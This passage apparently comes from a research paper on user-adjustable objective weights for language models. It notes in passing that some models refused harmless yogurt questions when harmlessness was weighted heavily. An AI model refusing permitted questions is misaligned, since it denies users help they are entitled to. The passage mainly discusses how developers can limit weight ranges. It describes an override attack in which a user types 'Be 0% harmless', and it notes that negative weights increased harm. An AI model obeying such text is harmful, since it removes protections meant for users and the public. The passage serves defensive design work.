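If users control the weights, someone could set harmlessness to zero and ask for help with a crime. Developers can limit the permitted range, in line with the proposal by Sorensen and colleagues for customisation within guardrails. For example, a service might let users choose any harmlessness weight from 0.4 to 0.9, or reserve the lower settings for approved customers.

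How easily a developer can enforce the limit depends on the method. With separate models, the developer only has to withhold the unsafe ones. With mixed parameters or predictions, the server can check the weights before combining anything. It should also reject negative weights, which made safety-trained models much more harmful in the earlier decoding experiment. These limits work only while the developer controls the server, because anyone who has the parameters can choose any weighting.

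Prompt conditioning is harder to protect because the weights are ordinary text. The server can put a safe weighting at the start of the prompt, but the user can still type "Be 0% harmless", and the developer has trained the model to follow such sentences. The developer would need to test this attack and train the model to ignore weights in the user's message. Experiments by Castillo and colleagues suggest that a separate control input can help, since their model was better than prompt-steered models at resisting text designed to undo the steering.

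A minimum weight also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. In the hunting example, the plain list scores highest whenever harmlessness has less than a third of the weight, so a minimum of 0.2 wouldn't rule it out. The weight needed to prevent a harmful answer could be higher or lower for a more dangerous question. Minimum scores, like those proposed by Agnihotri and colleagues, are closer to what a developer wants, but they usually apply to an average over many prompts. A developer who needs to block particular kinds of answers should use a separate safety check that the weighting can't change.

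An upper limit on harmlessness may also be useful. The models that refused to discuss yogurt did so when harmlessness had most of the weight, but a user who chose that setting probably wanted a careful assistant, not one that refuses harmless questions.
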